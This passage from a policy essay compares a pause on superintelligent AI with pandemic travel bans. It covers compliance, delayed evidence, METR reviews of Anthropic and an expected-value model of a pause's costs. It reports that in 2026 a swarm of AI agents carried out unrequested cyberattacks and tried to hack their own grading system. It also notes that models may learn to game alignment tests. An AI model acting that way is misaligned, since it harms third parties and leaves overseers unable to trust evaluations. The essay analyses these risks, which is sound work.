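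During a ban on superintelligence, people would also give up more than they would from cancelled flights, though the size of the loss is less certain. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban would forgo only part of those benefits because existing AI would remain in use, but a long delay could still lead to many deaths.

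A pause is worth little if nobody uses the time, as the travel bans of February 2020 showed. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted because models were then too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls current models a "gold mine" of insight. If he is right, the value of a pause depends on its timing, which complicates the note's advice that acting sooner is better. That advice was usually correct for an epidemic because containment becomes harder as infections multiply.

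Partial compliance is a more serious problem for AI than it was for the virus. New Zealand could protect itself by closing its border even while the virus spread elsewhere, but a country that declined to build superintelligence would still be exposed to one built abroad. Keeping out 90% of infected travellers delayed an outbreak by a few doubling times. If nine of ten leading developers stopped and the tenth was a few months behind, the world would gain those months but might end up with a less careful developer in the lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

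On the other hand, there are far fewer AI developers to watch than there were travellers. An infected passenger can start an epidemic unknowingly, whereas training a frontier model is deliberate and requires large data centres full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. Algorithms may become efficient enough to remove that advantage, but for now an agreement among a few companies and governments could cover most of the activity that matters. A quarantine covering most of the world's travel in 2020 would have required persuading far more people.

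Even developers who want a slowdown have found it hard to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

In 2020, governments that waited for deaths to rise were seeing the results of infections from about 20 days earlier. At the growth rate in the January studies, infections doubled nearly five times in those 20 days, growing about 30-fold. Outside checks on AI also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles three times a year, it roughly doubles in 113 days.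 Relative to the speed of growth, this delay is much shorter than the one in the epidemic.

The greater difficulty is that the evidence about AI risk may never become clear. By March 2020, researchers were converging on a fatality rate for the coronavirus, and the virus did not behave differently when it was measured. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

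METR's reviews during 2026 illustrate the problem. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, METR again judged the risk low for the July models, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

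Yudkowsky and Soares expect that no warning will be clear enough. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that serves as a warning would have to come from a weaker system. People could then blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the answer was to build a better AI for defence.

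A warning of roughly this kind came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that was grading their performance. Amodei writes in his September essay that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra, and Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Yudkowsky and Soares had called the world's earlier response to such signs a "collective shrug", and this response was stronger. But these steps were voluntary, and Anthropic, which took several of them, was still speeding up in November.

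Waiting for better evidence is therefore riskier with AI than with most dangers, though this does not justify every precaution. If tests are unreliable, it will also be hard to know whether a pause has made anything safer or when it can end.

### What a pause would have to achieve

Suppose governments are considering a two-year pause in developing more powerful AI. Let Δ be the amount by which the pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe, *L* the number of lives lost if the catastrophe happens, *B* the number of lives that AI would otherwise save each year, and *T* the length of the pause in years. Ignoring everything except lives, the pause is worth its cost when Δ*L* is greater than *BT*, or

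Δ > *BT* / *L*

This calculation assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and that each year of pause delays every medical benefit by a year. If those benefits would save 5 million lives a year, a two-year pause would lose 10 million lives, and it must lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.12 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, on average. If AI would save 30 million lives a year, about half the number of people who now die each year, the pause would lose 60 million lives and must lower the chance by at least 0.73 points.

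| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Net lives saved if AI would save 5 million a year | Net lives saved if AI would save 30 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | −9 million | −59 million |
| 0.1 points | −2 million | −52 million |
| 1 point | 72 million | 22 million |
| 5 points | 400 million | 350 million |

The verdict depends on Δ, the amount by which a pause would reduce the risk, and the ruin argument provides no value for it. Most people on both sides of this decision already accept the argument's claim that extinction is unacceptable. Amodei claims that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk, but he gives no figure either. The starting risk matters mainly as an upper limit on Δ. If METR is right that current models pose little danger, nearly all the benefit of a pause has to come from making later models safer.

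A government can use the same calculation to decide when to end a pause. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each year of pause removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year lowers the chance by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9, and so on. If AI would save 30 million lives a year, another year of pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance by at least 0.37 points, so the pause should end after ten years. If AI would save 5 million, the pause should last 27 years. Under the ruin argument, the pause would never end, because the risk never reaches zero.

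Counting future generations makes a pause look much better. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion lives. Even if a two-year pause led to 60 million deaths, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in two million. People who value the future this highly can reach nearly the same conclusion as Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb without treating the loss as infinite, provided the pause lowers the risk.

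A pause might not lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose again that this chance is 10% without a pause. If every developer complies and uses the time well, it falls to 8%. If a less careful developer continues in secret and builds advanced AI first, it rises to 11%. Let *c* be the probability that everyone complies. On average, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2*c* − (1 − *c*), or 3*c* − 1 percentage points. Counting only people now alive, the pause is worthwhile if *c* is above 37% when AI would save 5 million lives a year, and above 58% when it would save 30 million. If *c* is below a third, the pause makes extinction more likely, and the case against it grows stronger the more we value future generations.
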